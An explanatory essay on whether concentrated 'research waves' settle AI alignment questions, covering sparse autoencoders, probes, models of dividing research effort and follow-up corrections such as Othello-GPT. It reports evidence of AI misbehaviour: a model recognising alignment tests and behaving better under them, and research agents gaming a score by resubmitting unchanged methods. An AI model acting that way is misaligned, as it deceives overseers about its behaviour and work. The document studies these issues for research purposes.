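# Do fast research waves settle questions in AI alignment?

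## What is a research wave, and when has it settled a question?

Alignment research is the part of AI safety that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its main lines include interpretability (examining a system's internal components for signs of trouble), scalable oversight (using some AI systems to oversee others) and methods that keep a system responsive to human control.

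Much alignment research asks whether a method will work on systems more capable than today's, but researchers can only experiment on the systems they have. A method that works while a person can check the output may fail on a later system whose output nobody can check. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls this the superalignment problem: people may be unable to judge the actions of a system far more capable than themselves. Scalable oversight protocols, for example, have made progress in limited experiments, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models) using one in production. Meanwhile, developers increasingly rely on AI systems to check other AI systems, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)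 warns that human operators may struggle to verify that arrangement.

Attention in AI alignment research often moves in waves. A promising idea appears, many groups work on it for a year or two, and then most leave. On one view, waves let researchers find out quickly whether a method works and leave useful negative results behind. On the other, researchers duplicate work, take resources from less popular agendas, and judge methods after shallow exploration. Deciding between these views requires knowing what a wave is, what it could settle, and what the field gives up for it.

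### The basic tools of interpretability

One well-documented wave was about the sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a language model's internal computations into parts. The tool and its rivals are based on a few simple ideas.

A language model splits text into tokens, roughly word fragments, and processes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's **activations**. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, each list holds 2,304 numbers. A token's activations depend only on the text up to and including that token. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of two sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" are the same in both, because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later.

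A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that detects some property from a model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) assembles 113 probing tasks, one of which is to detect whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page. To build a probe for this task, a researcher runs the model on many headlines and records the activations *h* at the last token of each. She then fits weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for front-page headlines and low for the rest, and tests the probe on headlines she held back. The usual measure of success is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

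A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find what its maker thought to look for. A **sparse autoencoder (SAE)** starts without labels. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and each *z* is how strongly that direction is present. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the *z* values, which pushes nearly all of them to zero for each token. An entry in the dictionary is called a *latent*. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B. That is 32 latents for every number in the original list, and between 80 and 320 were active at a time. Researchers then name each latent by looking at the texts on which it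 is active. Early SAEs on small models, for instance, had a latent for DNA sequences. Researchers hoped that latents would turn out to be the concepts the model itself uses.

**Steering** means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. The simplest form adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations at some layer. The best-known demonstration is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic released briefly in 2024. Its researchers turned up the SAE latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model talked about the bridge constantly.

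A **baseline** is the simpler method that a new method must beat. For example, someone who wants a model to write a poem about baseball can search an SAE's dictionary for a baseball latent and turn it up, or they can type "Write a poem about baseball". The typed request is the baseline. If it produces the better poem, using the latent isn't worth the extra effort, at least for this purpose.

### The parts of a wave

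A research wave is a rapid rise in the number of people and papers on one idea, followed by a rapid fall. It has up to five parts: a first claim, a surge of papers, follow-up studies that test or reinterpret the claim, a verdict with public reasons, and a departure. Each part leaves traces that an outsider can check. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) wave had all five, with first claims in 2023, a surge in 2024, and critical comparisons and a prominent verdict in 2025. The interpretability researcher who writes as agarriga reported in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that people were telling him that SAEs do not work and that he should do something else, which he thought was an overcorrection.

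Other waves are incomplete. In silent fading, work on an idea stops without anyone publishing an account of why. Even a public departure is weak evidence that an idea failed, because people leave for other reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from its long-term programme of decomposing models into understandable components and towards work likely to matter immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Among the reasons he gives are a growing need to investigate misbehaviour in deployed models and a concern that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These are reasons to want other results sooner, and they leave open whether full decomposition is possible.

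A question is settled when informed researchers agree on the answer for stated reasons and that answer survives later, stronger tests. It isn't settled just because researchers have stopped working on it. Agreement isn't enough either, because researchers can agree without good evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. At the end of a wave, an observer can see whether researchers agree and why, but it takes longer to find out whether the answer survives, so any claim that a recent wave settled a question is provisional.

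### Findings, comparisons and long-term promise

"Does this method work?" can mean three questions of very different difficulty. A *finding question* is whether a reported result is true. A *comparison question* is whether a method beats simpler ones now. A *long-term question* is whether the method will help with the goal that motivated it, such as catching deception in a system more capable than its overseers.

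Finding questions are usually the easiest to settle because they concern something concrete, such as a particular model, dataset or measurement. Anyone with access can rerun the experiment, and a sceptic can propose another explanation and control for it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind controlled for one in 2025 while training probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Their harmful and harmless examples came from different collections, which differed in trivial formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, so a probe could have scored well by detecting brackets alone. The team made the formatting uniform, then tested the probes on prompts from other sources that were disguised with tricks absent from the training data.

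Some findings are hard to settle this way because there is nothing to check them against. Korznikov and colleagues could count how many true features an SAE recovered from artificial activations because they built those activations from 3,200 known directions. Nobody has such a list for a real language model, so there is no agreed test of whether latents match the model's own concepts.

Comparison questions are harder, since the answer depends on which rivals take part, how well each was tuned, and what counts as winning. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared many ways of making a model bring a given concept into its replies. A second language model graded every reply from 0 to 2 on three scales: presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades,

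score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which falls to zero if any one grade is zero. A reply that chants "baseball" and ignores the request therefore gains nothing from its full marks for baseball. Plain prompting came first and fine-tuning (further training of the model) second, with SAEs well behind.

A year later Jørgensen and Hansen reran the comparison with a different way of labelling latents, based on the topic tags that users attach to posts on the Stack Exchange forums, and chose the steering strength separately for each latent. SAEs still trailed prompting but now came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Jørgensen and Hansen also remark that comparing SAEs with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters to someone studying how models represent concepts, but not to a practitioner who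 only wants the model to produce a particular output.

The way a comparison is set up can also make a new method look better than it is. A researcher who tries fifty variants and reports the one with the best test score will often appear to beat the baseline by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this by asking whether a practitioner who chooses among five standard probing methods, using only validation data, gets better final test scores when SAE probes are added to the options. This narrower question is closer to the decision users face, and it is a good example of a comparison question that can be answered.

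Long-term questions concern systems that do not exist yet. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even once such a system exists, nobody could safely place it where it might do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests or weaker models with deliberately planted faults, and then judge how far the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues class this among tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Most sciences recover from such errors because later work exposes them. In alignment, an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anybody catches the mistake.

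*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind, gives an example of this difficulty. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers then steered the model by subtracting a direction for awareness of being evaluated, and misaligned behaviour returned at roughly 8%. The 0% correctly measured the model's behaviour under test but was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Steering fixed the test for Sonnet 4.5, but the aim is to do the same for much more capable models, for which Sonnet 4.5 is only a stand-in.

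*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) notes that deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) all have public benchmarks. It contrasts them with hard-to-supervise problems such as scalable oversight. Research waves will probably do better on the benchmarked problems, but even there, a benchmark result only answers a comparison question about current models.

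Smith and colleagues assumed that if SAEs will eventually be useful for ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible today. This is reasonable, because without some link between present results and long-term promise, no current experiment could count against a method, and researchers could pursue it indefinitely. But the assumption would mislead about any method that becomes useful only after long development. It can also be hard to tell why a method did badly. In Smith and colleagues' tests, SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent on unfamiliar prompts. The SAE may have failed to learn a concept that the model has, which might be fixable, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE was working as designed. The team wrote that telling fundamental problems from fixable ones is extremely hard. They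 still lowered the priority of SAE research, which is a sensible way to allocate their own time but does not settle whether SAEs will eventually be useful.

### What efficiency means

A wave is efficient if it yields many correct and lasting answers for what it costs. The cost comes in two currencies, researcher-years and calendar years, and from the yield one has to subtract what the same people would have achieved elsewhere. Let *A* be the number of correct and lasting answers, *R* the researcher-years spent, *T* the calendar years elapsed, and *B* the number of such answers that the same people would have produced per researcher-year on other work. Then

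net answers per researcher-year = A/R − B

net answers per calendar year = (A − B·R)/T

A verdict that later work overturns adds nothing to *A*, however quickly it came.

A wave can settle a question sooner but use more researcher time. Suppose a hundred people settle a question in 18 months, and a group of ten would have needed five years. The wave saves three and a half years but takes 150 person-years of work instead of 50.

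| | 100 people, 18 months | 10 people, 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years spent | 150 | 50 |
| Answers per calendar year | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Answers per 100 researcher-years | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Net answers per calendar year, if other work yields 1 per 300 researcher-years | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Net answers per calendar year, if other work yields 1 per 100 researcher-years | −0.33 | 0.10 |

The crowd answers the question more than three times as fast but uses three times the resources. It still produces more per calendar year if the researchers' other work is unproductive, but it causes a net loss if that work is moderately productive, even though everyone involved would remember answering the question in record time.

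How much speed matters depends on how soon the results are needed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team finds human-level AI within two to five years plausible enough that it especially values work that produces useful results in that time. Someone who shares this view, unlike someone who expects human-level AI to take decades, should accept a good deal of wasted work in exchange for an early answer.

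However, a large effort does not always produce early answers. The same team worked on SAEs for much of 2024 and later judged that, in the first six months after the method's breakthrough paper, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. It had been improving measures of reconstruction error that nobody knew how to translate into usefulness. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly complained that relatively few studies in the field had rigorously compared SAEs with standard baselines, even though SAEs had been the hot topic for a year and a half. Google DeepMind now aims to get a good signal within two weeks on whether a new direction is working, and tries the simplest methods first.

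*B* is the hardest quantity in the formulas to estimate, because nobody observes the research that did not happen. It still affects decisions. Google DeepMind's team said it had moved away from SAEs because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment, while denying that they were useless. That claim is about *B* as much as about SAEs, so more experiments on SAEs alone could not confirm it.

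## Why might concentrated effort settle a question quickly, and when does the argument fail?

The simplest argument for concentrated effort is that many teams can try many things at once. Suppose a method has ten plausible variants, each with an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a team needs three months to test one variant, a single team might need two and a half years to test them all, while ten teams need three months. If none works, the field finds out more than two years earlier with ten teams.

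Crowding also helps because rival teams understand each other's work well enough to find mistakes in it, and they gain by doing so. They can share code, datasets and trained models, so newcomers can start experiments without first building the tools. A quick failure also frees people who would otherwise have spent years on a method that does not work.

Concentrated effort is more valuable if powerful AI is near, because calendar time then matters more than researcher-years. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that the world had 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 researchers working on AI capabilities, and said that barely anyone was working on the core difficulties of alignment. OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven people at the time.

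That is a good reason to recruit more people, but it doesn't mean they should all work on the same idea. In a field of 300, a wave of 100 people takes a third of the workforce away from everything else. A near deadline also leaves less time to discover that a quick verdict was wrong.

### Does adding researchers save time?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes the job in about a quarter of the time. He observed that skilled newcomers with their own vision tend to push in a new direction instead of building on somebody else's. His example was Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early researchers, whose programmes he thought had no synergy. If he is right, alignment needs a lot of serial time, meaning time for steps that must happen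 in sequence, and hiring does little to shorten it.

Adding researchers speeds up only the work they can divide among themselves. Suppose a question takes 12 months of steps that must happen in order, plus 48 researcher-months of work that can be divided. Four people need 12 + 48/4 = 24 months, and sixteen people need 12 + 48/16 = 15 months. Quadrupling the team saves nine months, but it would save eighteen if all the work could be divided.

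Some people replied to Soares that perfect stacking is too high a bar, since few human projects speed up in proportion to the number of people on them. Others defended the scattering of researchers, arguing that if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, the best of twenty independent attempts will probably be much better than the best of five, even if nobody builds on anybody else's work. One commenter simulated this and found that the expected value of the best attempt grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, but conceded that Soares's point holds if each attempt needs a minimum time to produce results. Another suggested testing for overcrowding by checking whether even very productive researchers routinely find that someone has already had their ideas.

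Respondents also disagreed about the cause. One blamed the culture of the online forums where much alignment research appears, saying that people there enjoy reinventing concepts and win approval for it, whereas academic journals would make them build on earlier work. Another expected the problem to resolve itself as more people join the directions that prove better.

Soares was mostly talking about people who start research agendas, whereas most people in a wave join an existing one. The sparse autoencoder wave shows that many alignment researchers are willing to build on the same idea. But his point about serial time still applies to people who join, because a hundred short experiments run in parallel over a month can't show how a method behaves after a year of refinement.

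### How should a field divide its people?

Even if extra people speed up progress, it may be a mistake to put them all on the most promising method. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined eighteenth-century chemists choosing between the old phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. The evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49, so every chemist works on phlogiston. Then one experiment reverses the numbers, and every chemist switches. Each chemist has behaved reasonably, but anyone directing the community would want people working on both theories when the evidence is so close.

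Kitcher then made the problem precise. Chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule, and they can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. He assumed that at most one method can succeed, and that with *n* people on method *i* the chance of success is

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

Here *pᵢ* is the method's chance of success with unlimited people, and *k* is how quickly extra people help. Each new person adds less than the one before. If the community has *N* people and method 1 is the better one, the number who should work on method 1 is

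n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

up to a maximum of *N*. Suppose that *N* is 100, *k* is 0.05, and the two methods have a 60% and a 20% chance of success with unlimited people. The best division is then 61 people on the better method and 39 on the worse one, which gives a 74% chance that one of them succeeds. Putting all 100 on the better method gives only 60%, because the last few dozen people add almost nothing there.

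By the same formula, with these values of *p* and *k*, a community of only 20 should put everyone on the better method. Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until a critical mass of people has joined. Everyone should then work on the better method if it can use them all, and otherwise the community should divide. So a wave may be the best use of people when the field is small or the work needs a large team, but it becomes wasteful once the popular method has more people than it can use.

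Researchers choose their own topics, but Strevens (2003) argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that the way science gives credit helps to spread them out. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the reward, and others get nothing however close they were. Strevens explained the rule as a way of dividing effort among research programmes that benefits society.

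Suppose, using Kitcher's numbers, that all 100 people are on the better method and each is equally likely to be the one who succeeds. Each then has a 0.6% chance of the credit. Someone who moves to the neglected method has a chance of nearly 1%, so people who want the credit have a reason to leave. They keep leaving until about 85 people are on the better method and 15 on the worse one. This split is less even than would be ideal, and it gives the community about a 70% chance of success.

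Kitcher assumed that people can recognise a correct answer when a method delivers one, and rewarding whoever is first depends on the same assumption. This is much more reasonable for the structure of a molecule than for whether an oversight method will work on a system more capable than its overseers. Researchers therefore can't rely on credit or an optimal division of labour in the same way for the oversight question.

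### How a connected community can abandon a good idea

Sharing results quickly, an apparent advantage of a wave, can backfire. Zollman (2007) gives an example in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. Four medical researchers are deciding whether a new treatment is better than an old one, and they put the probability that it is at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two optimists try the new treatment and the two sceptics stay with the old one. The new treatment is better, but both optimists get mildly discouraging results, each 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better. When all four pool the evidence, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Everyone is now below 0.5, so nobody tries the new treatment again or finds out that it is better.

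Two unlucky results were enough, and with these numbers that happens 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would still have been about 0.56. She would have run another experiment, which might have corrected the error.

Zollman simulated larger groups with a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better. In every round, she uses whichever method she thinks is better, observes how well it worked, and uses Bayes' rule to update her belief on her own and her neighbours' results. Only work on the new method yields information, because everyone already knows how good the old one is. A run ends when everyone has gone back to the old method or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

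Zollman then varied who could see whose results. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees only her two neighbors' results. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. Across 10,000 runs at each size, the cycle reached the truth more often, but the complete network reached it faster. He also tested every possible network of up to six people and found the same trade-off. Networks with a larger share of the possible links tended to be less reliable. In a sparse network, a string of unlucky results discourages only a few people, while others carry on with the experiments.

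Limiting researchers' information is only one way to get this benefit. Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that it also helps if people start with strong opinions, because they take longer to abandon them. But combining strong opinions with limited information did worse than either alone, because the disagreement lasted too long. Similarly, in a different simulation in *Better than Best*, groups whose members moved to a randomly chosen better solution could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available.

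Zollman found the cycle's advantage using two treatments that were almost equally good, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten researchers making 1,000 trials each per round, the advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. Larger communities also got the right answer almost regardless of how they communicated. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100%. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle took 1,977.

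The effect was therefore strong only where learning was hard because there were few researchers, little data per round and methods of similar quality. Rosenstock and colleagues were unsure which real communities fit that description. A handful of groups comparing two similar interpretability methods on small datasets might fit it, but a wave of a hundred people looking for a large improvement probably would not. Even where the problem is real, they preferred other remedies to withholding data, such as requiring stronger evidence before anyone rejects a theory, or having a few stubborn researchers keep testing the less popular option.

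### Five failures and a shared flaw

Unlike real researchers, the simulated researchers can count on every result being a fair sample. They reach a wrong conclusion only through bad luck, so more data will usually correct it. If real teams all use the same faulty dataset or badly trained model, more data of that kind does not help.

Suppose a method has a 30% chance of working before anyone tests it. A study finds nothing 40% of the time if the method works and 80% of the time if it does not. Every null result therefore halves the odds that the method works, because 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. After five independent null results,

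odds = (0.3/0.7) × 0.5⁵ = 0.0134

which is a probability of about 1%. A field that gave up at this point would be acting sensibly.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all the studies share a flaw that guarantees a null result whether or not the method works. Without the flaw, the studies are independent and behave as before. Then

P(five nulls | works) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4⁵ = 0.505

P(five nulls | does not work) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵ = 0.664

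and by Bayes' rule

P(works | five nulls) = (0.3 × 0.505) / (0.3 × 0.505 + 0.7 × 0.664) ≈ 0.25

The same five failures leave the method with about a 25% chance, hardly less than before anyone tested it.

| Null results in a row | Chance the method works, if studies are independent | Chance the method works, if there is a 50% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 25% |
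| 2 | 10% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 28% |

If the tests might share a flaw, one null result is about as informative as five. Further nulls push the probability that the hypothesis is true back up towards 30%, because a long unbroken run of them suggests that something is wrong with the tests. After five nulls, the chance of a shared flaw has risen from 50% to 81%.

At that point, another study of the same kind would barely change the probability that the method works, so the field needs a different kind of study. If a sixth team uses methods that certainly avoid the flaw and also finds nothing, the probability drops from 25% to 14%. If that team gets a positive result, the probability rises to 49%.

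Sharing tools is one way a wave of research saves time, but it also weakens the argument that waves settle questions quickly. Teams that use the same dataset and trained model start quickly but inherit the same mistakes. If a few groups build their own tools, the field can keep most of the speed and still get most of the benefit of independent checks. The value of this apparently wasteful duplication becomes clear when one of those groups gets a different answer.

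Shared flaws can also produce false successes. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two ways a programme of automated alignment research could fail without sabotage. It might find no solution, and people would know it had failed. Or it might produce work that looks compelling but contains errors nobody detects, and people would wrongly believe it had succeeded. If an error makes every test too easy to pass, five passes provide as little evidence as the five failures above.

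### Intense effort with and without a scoreboard

Human research waves are hard to experiment on, but two studies from 2026 gave AI agents research problems and observed the results. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a long series of steps by itself. Both studies mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model.

Chen and colleagues tested intense effort on problems with clear scores. For each of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced the failure in a small language model. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents posted their results and code to a shared forum, where the others could copy and extend them.

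Every failure had three to five benchmarks. On each, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that did not improve on even one benchmark scored zero overall. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Another benchmark stayed hidden from the agents, to show whether improvements carried over to a test they had not optimised for.

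For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

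The comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it partly reflected luck. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which made the human proposals easy to beat.

The experiment produced some evidence that sharing helps. When the team removed the forum from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%. Without the initial literature review, the figure was 20.7% instead of 29.4%. But the team ran each condition only once, so the differences could be due to chance.

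The agents generated 1,601 methods but far fewer independent ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, which the agents had taken from the existing literature. This did not seem to matter within the experiment, since runs that explored more widely did not score higher. But when the team made agents propose more novel methods for two of the failures, the winning method for power-seeking did much better in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, while the one for sycophancy did worse. Agents that follow the literature may therefore miss a better method, but requiring novelty does not guarantee that they will find one.

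All of this depended on scores that reflected real improvement. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. The team also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a model has been working for days, and may take many long runs to observe. If so, nobody could test hundreds of ideas in a weekend, and serial time would matter again.

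Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded one result 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

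The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and began with hypotheses that the original authors found reasonable. But they dropped those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other had to design a detector for new data that differ from the data a model was built for. It tried and rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

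The Bayes calculation supports his point, because a small test often finds nothing even when an idea is good. If a test finds nothing 70% of the time when the idea works and 80% of the time when it does not, a null result lowers the chance that the idea works only from 30% to 27%. The agents had the resources for stronger tests, since both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers also raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

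Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit something, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, so the choice of model is probably not the whole explanation. Neither study compared a crowd with a small group on the same problem. In the open-ended study, each agent worked without rivals, so no other team could rerun a weak experiment before the agent gave up on the idea.

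## How fast have follow-up studies corrected first claims?

Researchers have sometimes shown within months that someone else's prominent claim about language models was wrong or incomplete. Of five well-known examples, four began with claims from 2022, when researchers had much weaker models than today's, and one began with a claim from June 2025. Some follow-ups overturned much more of the original claim than others, and in two cases the follow-ups had problems of their own.

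### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own flips them to her colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict a legal next move. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, given only as lists of moves, without the board. Othello-GPT predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time. When the team removed every game with a certain opening move from the training data, the rate was 0.02%, so memorising games could not explain the performance.

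Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which had one extra layer, cut the error to 1.7%. The team also altered the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

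The second half of that conclusion was awkward for interpretability, because linear probes and sparse autoencoders both rely on models representing concepts as directions in their activations. If a small game-playing model stored its board in some more complicated way, these tools might miss a lot in larger models. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether it did. Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, had reportedly predicted that the underlying representation was linear, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected it to be nonlinear.

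In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found the linear representation by changing the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise. Linear probes then got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with about 75% with black and white labels.

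A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = +1. Suppose the activations contain *m* and *t* as two separate directions. A linear probe for black can only compute

score = a·m + c·t + b

A disc can be black in two ways, which give scores of *a + c + b* and *−a − c + b*. It can be white in two ways, which give *a − c + b* and *−a + c + b*. Both pairs average *b*, so no choice of *a*, *c* and *b* can put every black disc above a threshold and every white disc below it. A nonlinear probe can multiply *m* by *t*, so Li's successful probes were probably doing part of the computation themselves.

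Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model used these directions. They flipped one disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.10 errors on average, versus 0.12 with Li's more complicated method and 2.72 with no intervention.

Nanda had announced the result in a forum post in March 2023, five months after the original paper. He did the core experiments in about 20 hours over a weekend, using the model and code Li had released. The formal paper followed in September, with Wattenberg as a co-author. It presents the result as an addition to Li's work, not a contradiction, which is fair because it corrected the form of the board representation, not the claim that one exists.

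That correction has held up well. In October 2023, another team reported in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that the linear representation also appeared in models of other sizes and affected their moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and compared them without probes, by mapping one model's activations onto another's. The models had learned very similar board features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (November 2025) took the linear board representation as established and looked for the neurons that act on it.

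A harder test came in October 2026. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how well someone could predict the board without working out any flips, just from who had played on each square and when. The answer was about 80% of squares. Garg calls this the floor, and scores a probe by how much of the remaining room it fills:

share = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The highest possible accuracy is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" covered 92% of the range between the floor and 100%. The linear probe for "black" and "white" scored about 74%, which is below the floor, so it gave no evidence that the model computes flips. This comparison supports Nanda's labels more strongly than the raw accuracies did.

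The linear account may still be incomplete. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, again got 99% accuracy with linear probes, which use 192 directions, three for each square. But they could derive those directions from a more compact structure that represents squares and colours separately and then combines them. They suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure.

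### Finding what a model "knows" without labels

Probes need labelled examples, but nobody could label statements true or false for a system that knows more than its overseers. In December 2022, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) as a way around this problem.

The method starts from yes–no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". A researcher makes two versions of each, one ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and one ending in "No" (x⁻), and records the model's activations for both. She subtracts the average "Yes" activations from the first group and the average "No" activations from the second, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. Then she trains a linear probe *p*, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, to minimise the average over all questions of

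loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
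| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The loss uses no labels. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has the kind of consistency the loss measures and that few other features in a language model are likely to, so a probe that minimises the loss should find what the model represents as true.

The first results suggested that CCS could separate the knowledge stored in a model from the answers it outputs. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead a model called UnifiedQA. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%.

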